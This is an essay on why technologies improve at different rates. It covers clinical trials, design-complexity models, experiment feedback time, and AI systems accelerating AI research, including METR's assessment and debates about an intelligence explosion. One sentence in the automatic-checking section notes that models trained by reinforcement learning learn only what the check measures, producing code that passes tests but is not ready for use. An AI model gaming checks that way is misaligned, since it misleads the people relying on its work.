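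Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had given its AI-developed drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. According to Respiratory Therapy, the trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and measure how fast their lung capacity declines over 52 weeks. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) describes the company's four-year plan.

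| Step | Planned period | Months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enrol the patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 |
| Treat the last patient and report results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 13 |
| Prepare the application | December 2029 to March 2030 | 3 |
| Regulator's review | March to September 2030 | 6 |

The disease itself accounts for only about 12 of these 48 months, because each patient is treated for a year. More than half the time is spent finding patients, with each centre enrolling an average of one every four months. Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so approval will come almost eleven years later even if everything goes to plan. AI probably saved between one and two and a half years. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, told reporters that once the molecule exists "you're moving with the speed of traffic". At the success rates in the table above,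 a drug that enters Phase 3 has about a 52 percent chance of approval.

### Treatments with large effects

Eroom's law counts every approval equally, so it doesn't reflect how much some recent medicines have achieved. In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of their Covid-19 vaccine, which enrolled about 43,000 people, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in an equally large placebo group fell ill with the disease. The vaccine's efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent. It works by giving cells *messenger RNA*, temporary instructions for making one of the virus's proteins, so that the immune system learns to recognise that protein.

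American regulators authorised a messenger RNA vaccine against COVID-19 eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. The genome sequence let researchers design the vaccine quickly, but they also relied on decades of earlier work on messenger RNA. Governments paid for doses in advance, and companies ran stages of development in parallel. The virus was spreading so widely that trials recorded enough cases to test the vaccine within a few months, which is rarely possible with a disease that develops slowly. Protection against infection faded over time and as new variants spread, though protection against severe illness lasted longer.

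Obesity drugs have improved in steps. The drugs in the table imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite, and tirzepatide also imitates a second hormone.

| Drug | Main trial published | Weight lost on the drug | Weight lost on placebo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liraglutide | 2015 | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| Semaglutide | 2021 | 14.9% | 2.4% |
| Tirzepatide | 2022 | 20.9% | 3.1% |

The weight loss from treatment, minus that from placebo, more than tripled in seven years. This is an improvement of 17 percent a year, the same rate as for lithium-ion battery prices, but the estimate is rough because it comes from three trials of different lengths. Patients usually regain much of the weight if they stop treatment.

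Semaglutide also reduces the risk of cardiovascular events. In a trial of 17,604 overweight people with cardiovascular disease but not diabetes, 6.5 percent of those on the drug had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 8.0 percent on placebo. The risk fell by about a fifth, but doctors would have to treat about 67 such people for a little over three years to prevent one of these events.

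Gene editing has produced some of the largest effects for individual patients. In sickle cell disease, misshapen red blood cells block blood vessels and cause severe pain. Casgevy, which British and American regulators approved in late 2023, uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to restart production of a healthy form of haemoglobin that the body normally makes before birth. In the main trial, 29 of 30 patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. But doctors must remove each patient's blood stem cells, edit them, and destroy the remaining bone marrow with chemotherapy before returning the edited cells. The treatment's US list price is $2.2 million, so few people with the disease have received it.

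In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare and often fatal metabolic disorder, using a gene-editing therapy that a team designed for his mutation and made in about six months. Afterwards he could eat more protein and take less medicine. The therapy needed no Phase 3 trial because it was made for him alone, but one patient without a comparison group can't show how well the method works in general.

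## How the design of a technology limits its improvement

One proposed reason why some technologies improve faster than others is that their parts are easier to change separately. Sometimes an engineer can replace one part and leave the rest alone, but in other cases one change forces several more. When Westinghouse gave its AP1000 reactor a new cooling system, for example, it had to make the steel shell five times as thick. The number of parts that must change together is the technology's *design complexity*. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a mathematical model of how design complexity affects the rate of progress.

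### A model of trial and error

The model describes a technology as a set of parts, each with its own cost, and a map of which parts depend on which. A part can also be a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a factory might do first with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. An inventor repeats four steps:

1. Pick a part at random.
2. Use the map to find every part whose cost depends on it. With the first part, these make a cluster of d parts.
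3. Draw a new cost at random for every part in the cluster.
4. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than the cluster's old total. Otherwise, return to the old design.

Suppose new costs fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and earlier improvements have brought every part down to 0.1. If the cluster is a single part, one attempt in 10 succeeds. In a cluster of three, one very cheap new part is not enough, because the other two get new costs as well and all three must add up to less than 0.3. That happens about once in 220 attempts. In a cluster of ten, it happens about once in 3.6 million. As long as the cluster's total cost, C, is no more than 1, the formula is

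chance of success = C^d / d!

where d! is 1 × 2 × … × d. Success also becomes rarer as the technology improves. When every cost halves, the chance of the next success halves for a single part, but falls 8-fold for a cluster of three and 1,024-fold for a cluster of ten.

Some parts are harder to improve than others, even alone. The model represents this difficulty by a number γ: the chance that a random new version of a part costs less than c is proportional to c^γ when c is small. If γ is 1, halving a part's cost makes it half as likely that the next attempt will beat it. If γ is 2, the next attempt is a quarter as likely to succeed. For a whole cluster, the chance of success is proportional to c^(γd). Each success removes, on average, a fixed fraction of the cost, so the average progress per attempt is proportional to the cost multiplied by the chance of success:

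dc/dt = −K × c × c^(γd)

Here t is the number of attempts and K is a constant. After a slow start, the solution approaches a power law:

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

This is the formula for an experience curve, with attempts in place of cumulative production. The table shows what it implies when γ is 1.

| Parts that change together (d) | Cost after attempts double | Cost after ten doublings | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
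| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 2 times as many |
| 3 | 79% | 10% | 8 times as many |
| 10 | 93% | 50% | 1,024 times as many |

With a cluster of three, cost falls by roughly 20 percent per doubling, which is typical of real experience curves, including the one for solar panels. If attempts grow exponentially, the model's improvement rate is their growth rate divided by γd. If attempts grow by 30 percent a year and γ is 1, the three designs in the table would improve by 30, 10 and 3 percent a year.

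Having more parts prolongs a technology's slow start but doesn't affect its long-run rate of improvement. A chip with billions of transistors can therefore improve faster than a machine with a few thousand parts, if engineers can change the transistors without disturbing much else.

### When one part holds back the rest

In most real designs, some parts have many connections and others have few. A part can improve when the inventor picks it, or when the inventor picks another part whose cluster includes it. In the long run, the smallest cluster that includes a part matters most to its improvement, because changes to that cluster succeed most often. The size of this smallest cluster varies from part to part. The part for which it is largest improves most slowly, and that size replaces d in the exponent.

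The part that improves most slowly eventually makes up nearly all of the cost. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $90 goes on parts that improve alone and $10 on a part that can change only in a cluster of ten. If these follow the first and last rows of the table, respectively, then after ten doublings of attempts the $90 falls to 9 cents and the $10 to $5. The slow part is then 98 percent of the cost, and further work on the others can save at most 9 cents.

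*Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution* (Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues, 2023) separates solar hardware from "soft technology", meaning the permit procedures, supply chains and installation practices needed to deploy it. The cost of an installed solar system has fallen by more than 99 percent since 1980, but soft technology contributed only 10 to 15 percent of the fall, according to MIT News' *To improve solar and other clean energy tech, look beyond hardware*. Designing and installing a plant now typically accounts for 35 to 64 percent of its cost. Hardware improvements spread around the world, but improvements in procedures mostly stayed in the countries that developed them.

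Solar power also shows that links between parts can help. Panel efficiency doubled between 1980 and 2017, which cut the cost of a system by 17 percent. About 40 percent of that saving came from lower soft costs, presumably because installers needed fewer panels for the same power. The model leaves out this benefit, because it treats a link only as one more cost that has to come out well by chance.

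A single slow part also makes progress come in jumps. Suppose this part costs $100 and can be redesigned only together with three others, which are already almost free. With γ at 1, a successful redesign brings the combined cost of the four parts to $80 on average, split about equally among them. The three easy parts soon become almost free again, which leaves the hard one at about $20. One successful redesign has then led to a cost reduction of about 80%, but such redesigns are rare. When McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven parts, cost fell in uneven steps if one part was much slower to improve than the others. If four parts were equally slow, their jumps came at different times and the total cost fell fairly smoothly.

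Electronic components improve in jumps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million product records to track 29 measures of performance, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They counted a year as part of a burst if the best products improved by more than about 26 percent, and 78 percent of bursts lasted only one year. Information about competitors and the range of products on sale did not help them forecast the next burst. They didn't map how the components' parts depend on one another, so bottlenecks are only one possible cause of the bursts. Uneven progress also isn't necessarily slow, since electronics improves quickly overall.

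### Testing the model across technologies

There is a physical reason to expect chips to have lower design complexity than engines. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) summarises an argument by the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared chips with complex machines that combine mechanical, electrical and optical parts. Chips process information, which takes very little power, so designers can arrange circuits to barely affect their neighbours. Machines that transmit a lot of power work efficiently only when their parts are closely matched. They also produce heat and other side effects in proportion to their power. Designers who have to save weight and space then give a single part several jobs, which makes the parts of the design even more dependent on each other.

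Testing the model directly would require dependency maps for many technologies with known improvement rates. Basnet and Magee found only one such map, because making one requires long interviews with engineers. Instead, they searched the 100 most-cited patents in each of 27 fields for six words or word stems that often signal conflicts between parts: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". One patent, for instance, described the need to prevent a capacitor's liquid from leaking and damaging nearby components.

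Fields in which these words were rarer tended to improve faster. The correlation between a field's improvement rate and the inverse of its word count was 0.56, which accounts for about 31 percent of the variation in improvement rates. In 20 random selections of 14 fields, the correlation stayed between 0.41 and 0.81. Aircraft and power transmission had the highest counts.

This supports the model, though the measure is crude. Inventors may write about failures and disadvantages because a problem is difficult, even if it involves only one part. CT and MRI scanners had some of the lowest counts, yet Basnet and Magee describe the MRI machine as so complex that mapping it would be laborious.

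They also expect improvement to depend on how strongly performance responds to a change in size. Halving the width of a transistor, for example, lets four times as many fit in the same area, whereas most machines gain far less from shrinking.

Another weakness of the model is that researchers have no good way to measure γ separately. A technology with γ = 3 and d = 1 improves exactly as fast as one with γ = 1 and d = 3, so researchers cannot infer from slow progress alone that a technology's parts are too closely connected. Jessika Trancik, one of the model's creators, told MIT News that it was most useful for comparing technologies "whose components are similar, but whose design complexity is different", such as two kinds of solar cell. The model is much harder to apply to software and reactors, because their components are so different.

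### Standard units made in factories

Engineers can lower design complexity by dividing a product into *modules*, units whose parts are strongly connected to each other but have few connections to other units. If every module follows the same rules about size, shape and connections, a manufacturer can improve one without redesigning its neighbours. Standard modules also suit factories, where workers make the same unit thousands of times and can test a change on a small batch.

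Technologies built in small units tend to become cheaper faster. *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* (Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan, 2020) compared 41 technologies, from household appliances to hydroelectric plants. On its fitted line, costs fall with each doubling of cumulative capacity by more than 17 percent for units under 10 kilowatts and by less than 11 percent for units over 100 megawatts. Over the 20 doublings from one megawatt to one terawatt, a technology whose cost falls by 11 percent per doubling ends up about four times as expensive as one that starts at the same cost and falls by 17 percent.

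However, size explained only 22 percent of the variation, and most of the products with the highest learning rates were devices that use energy, such as air conditioners, so the type of product may matter more than its size. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) found that size explained about a third of the variation in learning rates, and the relationship held even after removing the savings from building larger units. The paper also found that the cheaper devices have fewer parts. But in McNerney and colleagues' model, improvement depends on how many parts change together, so this finding doesn't by itself support the model.

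Factories can also lower costs without reducing design complexity. A larger factory usually has lower costs per unit, and Wilson and colleagues cite research that attributes more than a third of the fall in solar panel costs between 2001 and 2012 to larger factories. Small units are also cheap to build and scrap, so their makers can afford more attempts. But bigger units sometimes help too. Wilson and colleagues cite the increasing size of American coal plants, which accounts for almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of coal power between 1908 and 1970.

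Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, identify the need for customisation as a separate cause of slow learning. The same solar panel works in Spain and Chile, but builders must adapt a nuclear plant to the ground, water supply and national rules, so lessons from one site may not apply at the next. IIT Delhi reports that the pair compared 12 technologies, and that complex designs are also very hard to simulate or test in a laboratory.

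*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) is the largest study of modular construction, covering 11,011 projects, but its evidence is weaker than its size suggests. Solar farms in the study exceeded their budgets by 1 percent on average, and nuclear plants by 120 percent. The paper classes solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines as fully modular. These projects went over budget by 12 percent on average, compared with 54 percent for all the others.

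But they had no accepted way to measure modularity, and the four project types they classed as modular were the four with the smallest overruns in their own data, so a large difference was almost certain. Pipelines make up 437 of the 612 modular projects, and their average overrun of 14 percent is close to the 15 percent for roads, which the researchers put in the other group. They also treat power transmission as almost perfectly modular, although it ranks among the most interconnected fields by Basnet and Magee's word counts. And an overrun shows how badly planners predicted a cost, not whether that cost falls over time.

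### Reactors, organisms and software

For reactors built on site, the model is partly an illustration. The thicker steel of the AP1000 is a documented case of one change forcing another, but Eash-Gates and colleagues measured what reactors cost, not how many of their parts change together. The model also can't explain why American reactors became more expensive. An inventor in the model rejects every change that raises the cost of a cluster, so the total cost can only fall or stay the same. The slow site work and new safety rules that Eash-Gates and colleagues describe could explain the increase.

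The model applies to living organisms only by analogy. A drug developer cannot redesign the patient, and a molecule that blocks one protein may affect others throughout the body. Some treatments partly avoid this problem by working on a part that can be changed separately. The makers of Casgevy, a gene therapy, edit blood stem cells outside the body and can check the cells before returning them to the patient. A company that makes messenger RNA vaccines can write new instructions for a new virus and deliver them in the same fatty particle. In both cases, doctors still have to find out how the treatment affects the whole person.

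Software seems to fit the model best, because programmers can choose where to put the boundaries between parts. A programmer can replace the routine that sorts a list without touching the rest of the program, as long as the new routine accepts the same input and returns the same output. Singh and colleagues found that the fastest-improving fields in their survey are mostly based on software, but they only conjecture that interactions between parts are a cause. Modular code doesn't guarantee easy projects. The 5,360 information technology projects in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data exceeded their budgets by an average of 73 percent.

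### What counts as a part of a neural network

Neural networks, the kind of software behind current AI, seem to contradict the model because they improve extremely quickly even though their parts are tightly connected. A large language model has billions of *weights*, numbers adjusted during training, which together produce its answers. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* describes this interdependence as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", because adding or altering one input may change the best way to use all the others. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) extends the warning to settings such as the number of layers, and argues that machine learning can erode the boundaries that keep ordinary software modular.

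If each weight in a neural network counted as a part, McNerney and colleagues' model would predict almost no progress. In a cluster of only 1,000 parts, halving the cost would take 2^1000 times as many attempts. But training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, then adjusts all the weights together to reduce it, instead of drawing new ones at random. This calculation takes only a few times as much computing as running the network once, however many weights there are. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that a designer with some knowledge should do better than random search, and training is an extreme case of this. Nobody can do the same calculation for a reactor and its construction site, or for a patient.

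Researchers themselves work with much larger parts, such as the training algorithm or the method a network uses to keep track of word order. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that changed such parts one at a time in a small language model and measured how much computing each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer parts cut the computing needed by less than half. Because the researchers could swap the parts separately, design complexity at this level seems fairly low.

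The parts still affected one another. Multiplying their separate gains gives a predicted 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency from an LSTM, an older type of network, to a modern one, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

Two larger changes produced 88 percent of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the switch from LSTMs to the *transformer*, the design behind today's large language models, and the other was a better balance between network size and the amount of training data. The researchers extrapolated these estimates from networks with at most 29 million weights. The transformer replaced the whole arrangement of parts. McNerney and colleagues' model cannot represent such a change because its map of connections is fixed. A transformer is also largely a stack of layers with the same structure, so developers can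 enlarge it by adding layers, much as engineers enlarge a solar farm by adding panels.

AI fits the model if we count the components that researchers swap as its parts, but contradicts it if we count the weights. McNerney and colleagues note that coarse and detailed maps of the same technology generally give different design complexities. Users could therefore make the model fit almost any rate of progress by choosing the level of detail after seeing the result. A fair test would have to fix that level in advance and apply it to the slower technologies as well.

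## How long an experiment takes to give an answer

McNerney and colleagues' model counts attempts, but an attempt takes far longer in some fields than in others. The *feedback time*, the time between trying an idea and learning whether it worked, may explain much of the gap in progress between fields. A programmer who changes a line of code can run the program's tests within a minute. A chemist may wait two weeks for an assay, a laboratory test of what a substance does to a protein or cells. A drug's clinical trials take more than six years on average.

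| Test | Feedback time | Tests in ten years, one after another | Cost remaining in the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 1 minute | about 5 million | 0.6% |
| Laboratory assay | 2 weeks | 260 | 16% |
| Clinical programme | 6 years | 1.7 | 84% |

The last column applies the model's formula, with γ set to 1, to a technology in which three parts change together. Design complexity is the same in every row, so the results differ only because of feedback time.

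In practice nobody makes five million changes to a program one by one, because people need time to think of the next change:

number of trials = total time / (thinking time + feedback time)

Suppose a programmer thinks for 59 minutes before each one-minute test. An AI system that thinks for one minute before each test can run 30 times as many tests in the same time. But faster thinking hardly shortens a six-year clinical programme.

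### Parallel tests and simulation

Running more tests in parallel doesn't add rounds, and researchers can only learn between rounds. Suppose a laboratory can run 1,000 tests of random variants. If it runs them all at once, the best variant will on average be 3.24 standard deviations better than the starting point. If it runs ten rounds of 100 and starts each round from the last winner, each round gains about 2.5 standard deviations, for a total of about 25, as long as the variants keep differing as much as they did at first. Real gains usually shrink from round to round, but learning between rounds is still a large advantage.

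Medicine benefits from parallel tests too. In 2020 the British RECOVERY trial compared several Covid-19 treatments at once and found within about 100 days that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives. The trial was quick partly because the outcome of severe Covid-19 is usually clear within weeks. The same design could not have sped up a trial of a drug for lung scarring, because the effect takes about a year to show.

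Simulation shortens the wait for an answer by replacing a physical test with a calculation, but it has to be accurate. On Scannell and Bosley's formula, a simulation whose scores have a correlation of 0.2 with results in patients finds a molecule 0.97 standard deviations above average after scoring a million. A laboratory test with a correlation of 0.5 finds one 1.62 standard deviations above average after testing only 1,000. Chip designers can simulate a circuit very accurately before a factory makes it, but nobody can simulate a whole patient that accurately.

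### Automatic checking

In software and mathematics, a computer can often both run the test and check the answer, so AI systems can train on their own attempts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The program scores code by running tests, and scores mathematics by comparing the answer with a known one or by checking each step of a proof written in a formal language. If each check takes one second, 10,000 processors can do 864 million checks a day without anyone reading the results.

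The model learns only what the check measures, however, and as METR found, code that passes automatic tests is often not ready for use.

Robots practise far more slowly. The company Figure reported in late 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded about 90,000 metal parts over 11 months at a BMW factory. The 10,000 processors could check that many programs in nine seconds. Robots also break things, and somebody has to reset the scene after a failed attempt. They don't have anything like the internet's store of text to learn from before they start practising. In a wet laboratory, where researchers work with liquids and living cells, they have to wait for the cells to grow.

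### Robots and automated laboratories

OpenAI used simulation to make up for the shortage of practice. In 2019 it trained a robot hand's control software on a Rubik's cube for the equivalent of about 13,000 simulated years. The real hand then solved the hardest scrambles 20 percent of the time. Bob McGrew, who later led OpenAI's research, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that this one problem had taken years. He said a start-up such as Physical Intelligence could now cover many tasks in months, from folding laundry to packing egg crates, because language models and better vision software give robots a head start. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that further practice on real robots had more than doubled their speed at some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso.

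How long an experiment takes to give an answer depends on how rare the failure is, as well as on how long each test lasts. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had covered 127 million miles without a driver and, by the company's own comparison, had about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. Showing that they also cause fewer deaths takes longer, because deaths are rarer. Americans have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a fleet that was no safer would still have a 5 percent chance of covering 300 million miles without one (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Waymo would need about that many miles without a fatal crash to be reasonably sure its cars cause fewer deaths.

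In factories, much of the delay comes from setting up machinery. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), a Ukrainian report of a podcast interview with McGrew, says a conventional automated line takes half a year to build and becomes useless when the shape of a part changes. Human workers can switch to a new design in about seven days, and McGrew's new company, Arda, wants robot lines to match that. Its measured gain so far is in simulating the assembly of one component, which took an engineer at the weapons maker Anduril 90 minutes instead of several days.

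Automated laboratories can already run large numbers of experiments, but only in a few rounds. In early 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 chemical mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots tested them in six rounds, and the cost of making the protein fell by 40 percent. People still had to handle the ingredients and correct the procedures.

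Checking the results is also difficult. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported that its robots had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists reanalyzed the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new. The laboratory's software had misread many of the measurements, so many of its quick results were wrong.

### AI systems that do AI research

AI has an advantage over other technologies because AI systems can do AI research, whereas a better battery doesn't help design the next one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 percent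 of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

The most detailed outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They found that an index combining many benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if the true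 figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration, but was much less sure how much AI had contributed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's figure of about 80 percent as a guess, and adds that other factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, a usual weakness of test scores.

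Outsiders can't check the central conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

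If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument treats a model's ability as the result of two factors:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

The growth rates of the two factors add. If they used to be equal, and training compute still grows at its old rate, then algorithmic efficiency has to grow three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, then

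pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With no extra experiment compute, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times faster, but such reports can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20 percent faster when they were 19 percent slower. METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but judged the data unreliable, mainly because many programmers refused to work without AI. METR thinks the newer tools probably help more. Anthropic's contributors now merge eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers on standard economic assumptions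 that researchers' output has more than doubled, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

### Do computing experiments limit AI research?

The usual argument for an *intelligence explosion*, rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI, treats researchers' labour as the scarce input. If AI automates a share a of that labour, progress speeds up by a factor of

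1 / (1 − a)

In an interview that InternetUA reported in November 2026, McGrew said it was simply wrong to argue that automating 50 percent of research doubles its pace and automating 99 percent makes it a hundred times as fast. When he ran research at OpenAI, he said, the limit was the supply of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and the networks connecting them. He estimates that laboratories now use their GPUs at about 35 percent of the best possible efficiency for making discoveries, and that full automation could raise this to 90 percent. That would be a large but one-time gain of about 2.6 times. Going from 90 to 99 percent would add only another 10 percent.

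An experiment on an AI model also takes time, and it occupies chips while it runs. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that training a new leading model takes about three months. At that rate, only 40 training runs could be done one after another in ten years, far fewer than the 260 laboratory assays. Researchers avoid most of this wait by testing ideas on small models first, but some ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one.

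Ramez Naam, a technology writer who was early to predict cheap solar power, doubts, because of diminishing returns, that AI improving itself will lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026), he reports that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. He finds that adding agents in parallel solves problems faster but helps much less with harder ones. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

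A simple model shows what that means. Suppose that software quality, A, doubles r times whenever the total research effort so far doubles, and that AI systems do all the research, so that effort accumulates in proportion to A. If r is below 1, then in the long run

A ∝ t^(r/(1−r))

Naam's estimate corresponds to an r of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, if it is on the same scale. At 0.2, quality doubles only when the total elapsed time has grown 16-fold, so progress keeps slowing. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The evidence is too uncertain to tell whether the true value is above or below 1.

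Cotra's square-root formula offers a reply to McGrew because it allows large gains even with a limited supply of experiments. With the same experiment compute, 100 times as much labour makes algorithmic progress ten times as fast. On McGrew's figures, no amount of labour could make it more than 2.9 times as fast. The disagreement depends on how far better thinking can replace experiments, for instance by choosing more informative ones or getting the same answer from a smaller model. METR's finding that the pace has doubled is consistent with both views, but it weakens Naam's September claim that there were no signs of acceleration. In July, METR (2026) had considered limits on data, computing and experiments, and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

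Feedback time would still set the pace of an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth cannot become infinitely fast while each generation of AI takes a fixed time to produce. If each generation took three months and brought a tenfold improvement, the total improvement after a year would be 10,000-fold, which is extraordinarily fast but finite. If the first generation took three months and each later one took half as long as the one before, the total time would never exceed six months, however many generations there were.

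### Cases that fit badly

Batteries became about 17 percent cheaper each year, even though testing how they age is slow. At three charges a day, a cell that should survive 1,000 charges takes 11 months to test. In 2019 a team from MIT, Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute used data from a cell's first 100 charges to predict how many it would survive, with an average error of about 9 percent. Some of the cells lasted 2,300 charges. A year later, researchers used such predictions to search 224 ways of charging a battery quickly in 16 days instead of more than 500. Much of the fall in battery prices also came from better manufacturing, where manufacturers can see within days whether a change has reduced waste.

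Manufacturers can also start selling before the slowest test is over. Many solar panels carry a 25-year warranty, but no company waits 25 years to launch a panel, because it can replace any that fail early. Regulators make drug companies wait for the evidence because patients may die if a company is wrong. Slow feedback therefore delays a technology most when its makers must have the test results before they can sell it.

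Candles are a problem for the idea that quick experiments lead to fast progress. Testing one takes a few hours, yet Singh and colleagues estimate that candles improve by only 2.8 percent a year. Perhaps there is little left to improve, or few people are working on them.

Progress on antibiotics has been slow even though experiments give quick answers. Researchers can learn overnight whether a substance kills bacteria in a dish, and most infections clear up or get worse within weeks, so clinical trials can be fairly short. But few new classes of antibiotic have reached patients since the 1980s. Many substances that kill bacteria in a dish are toxic to people or cannot reach the infection. Doctors also keep new antibiotics in reserve to slow the spread of resistance, so companies sell little of them.

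## Research effort, investment and regulation

Antibiotics sell poorly, so few companies work on them, and slow progress may come partly from this lack of effort. AI has attracted researchers and money very quickly, and developers in the United States need no licence to release a new model. Differences in effort, money and law could explain some of the gap between AI and the slower technologies.

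### More researchers for the same progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the research effort in several fields with the progress it produced. They define

research productivity = yearly growth rate / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is a field's research spending divided by the average income of male university graduates. It estimates how many skilled people the money could hire, even if some of it pays for equipment. If 1,000 researchers once raised crop yields by 2 percent a year and it now takes 2,000 to do the same, research productivity has halved. These figures come from a 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues.

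| Field | Period | Increase in effort | Fall in research productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Corn yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs approved per year | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease, effort measured by clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
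| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

Chipmakers kept Moore's law going only by increasing their research effort 18-fold. The drug figures show a milder decline than Eroom's law, over a later period. Research productivity doesn't always fall, however. For cancer, it rose until the mid-1980s, when each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure had fallen to just over one.

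Bloom and colleagues connect effort and progress with a formula that holds when both grow steadily:

growth rate of the technology = growth rate of research effort / β

β measures how quickly each advance makes the next one harder. Chip research grew by 6.8 percent a year and chip density by 35 percent, so β for chips is about 0.2. It is 3.4 for the whole economy and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn. Corn seed research grew slightly faster than chip research, yet yields of the main American crops rose by about 1.5 percent a year. Growth in research effort therefore can't explain why chips improved so much faster than corn.

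The formula also implies that even a large research force will make slower and slower progress if it never grows. This may be why Singh and colleagues found almost no relation between how many patents a field has and how fast it improves.

Effort explains much more of the difference between AI and chips. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, according to an estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites staff growth of two- to threefold a year at leading AI laboratories, and a threefold gain each year in the efficiency of training algorithms. On the continuous scale that Bloom and colleagues use, staff grew by about 85 percent a year and efficiency by 110 percent, which gives a β of roughly 0.8.

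If that is right, the difficulty of finding advances rises faster for AI algorithms than it did for chips. AI still progressed faster because its research effort grew about 12 times as fast. If AI research staff grew by 6.8 percent a year, as in chip research, the formula predicts that algorithms would become only about 9 percent more efficient each year.

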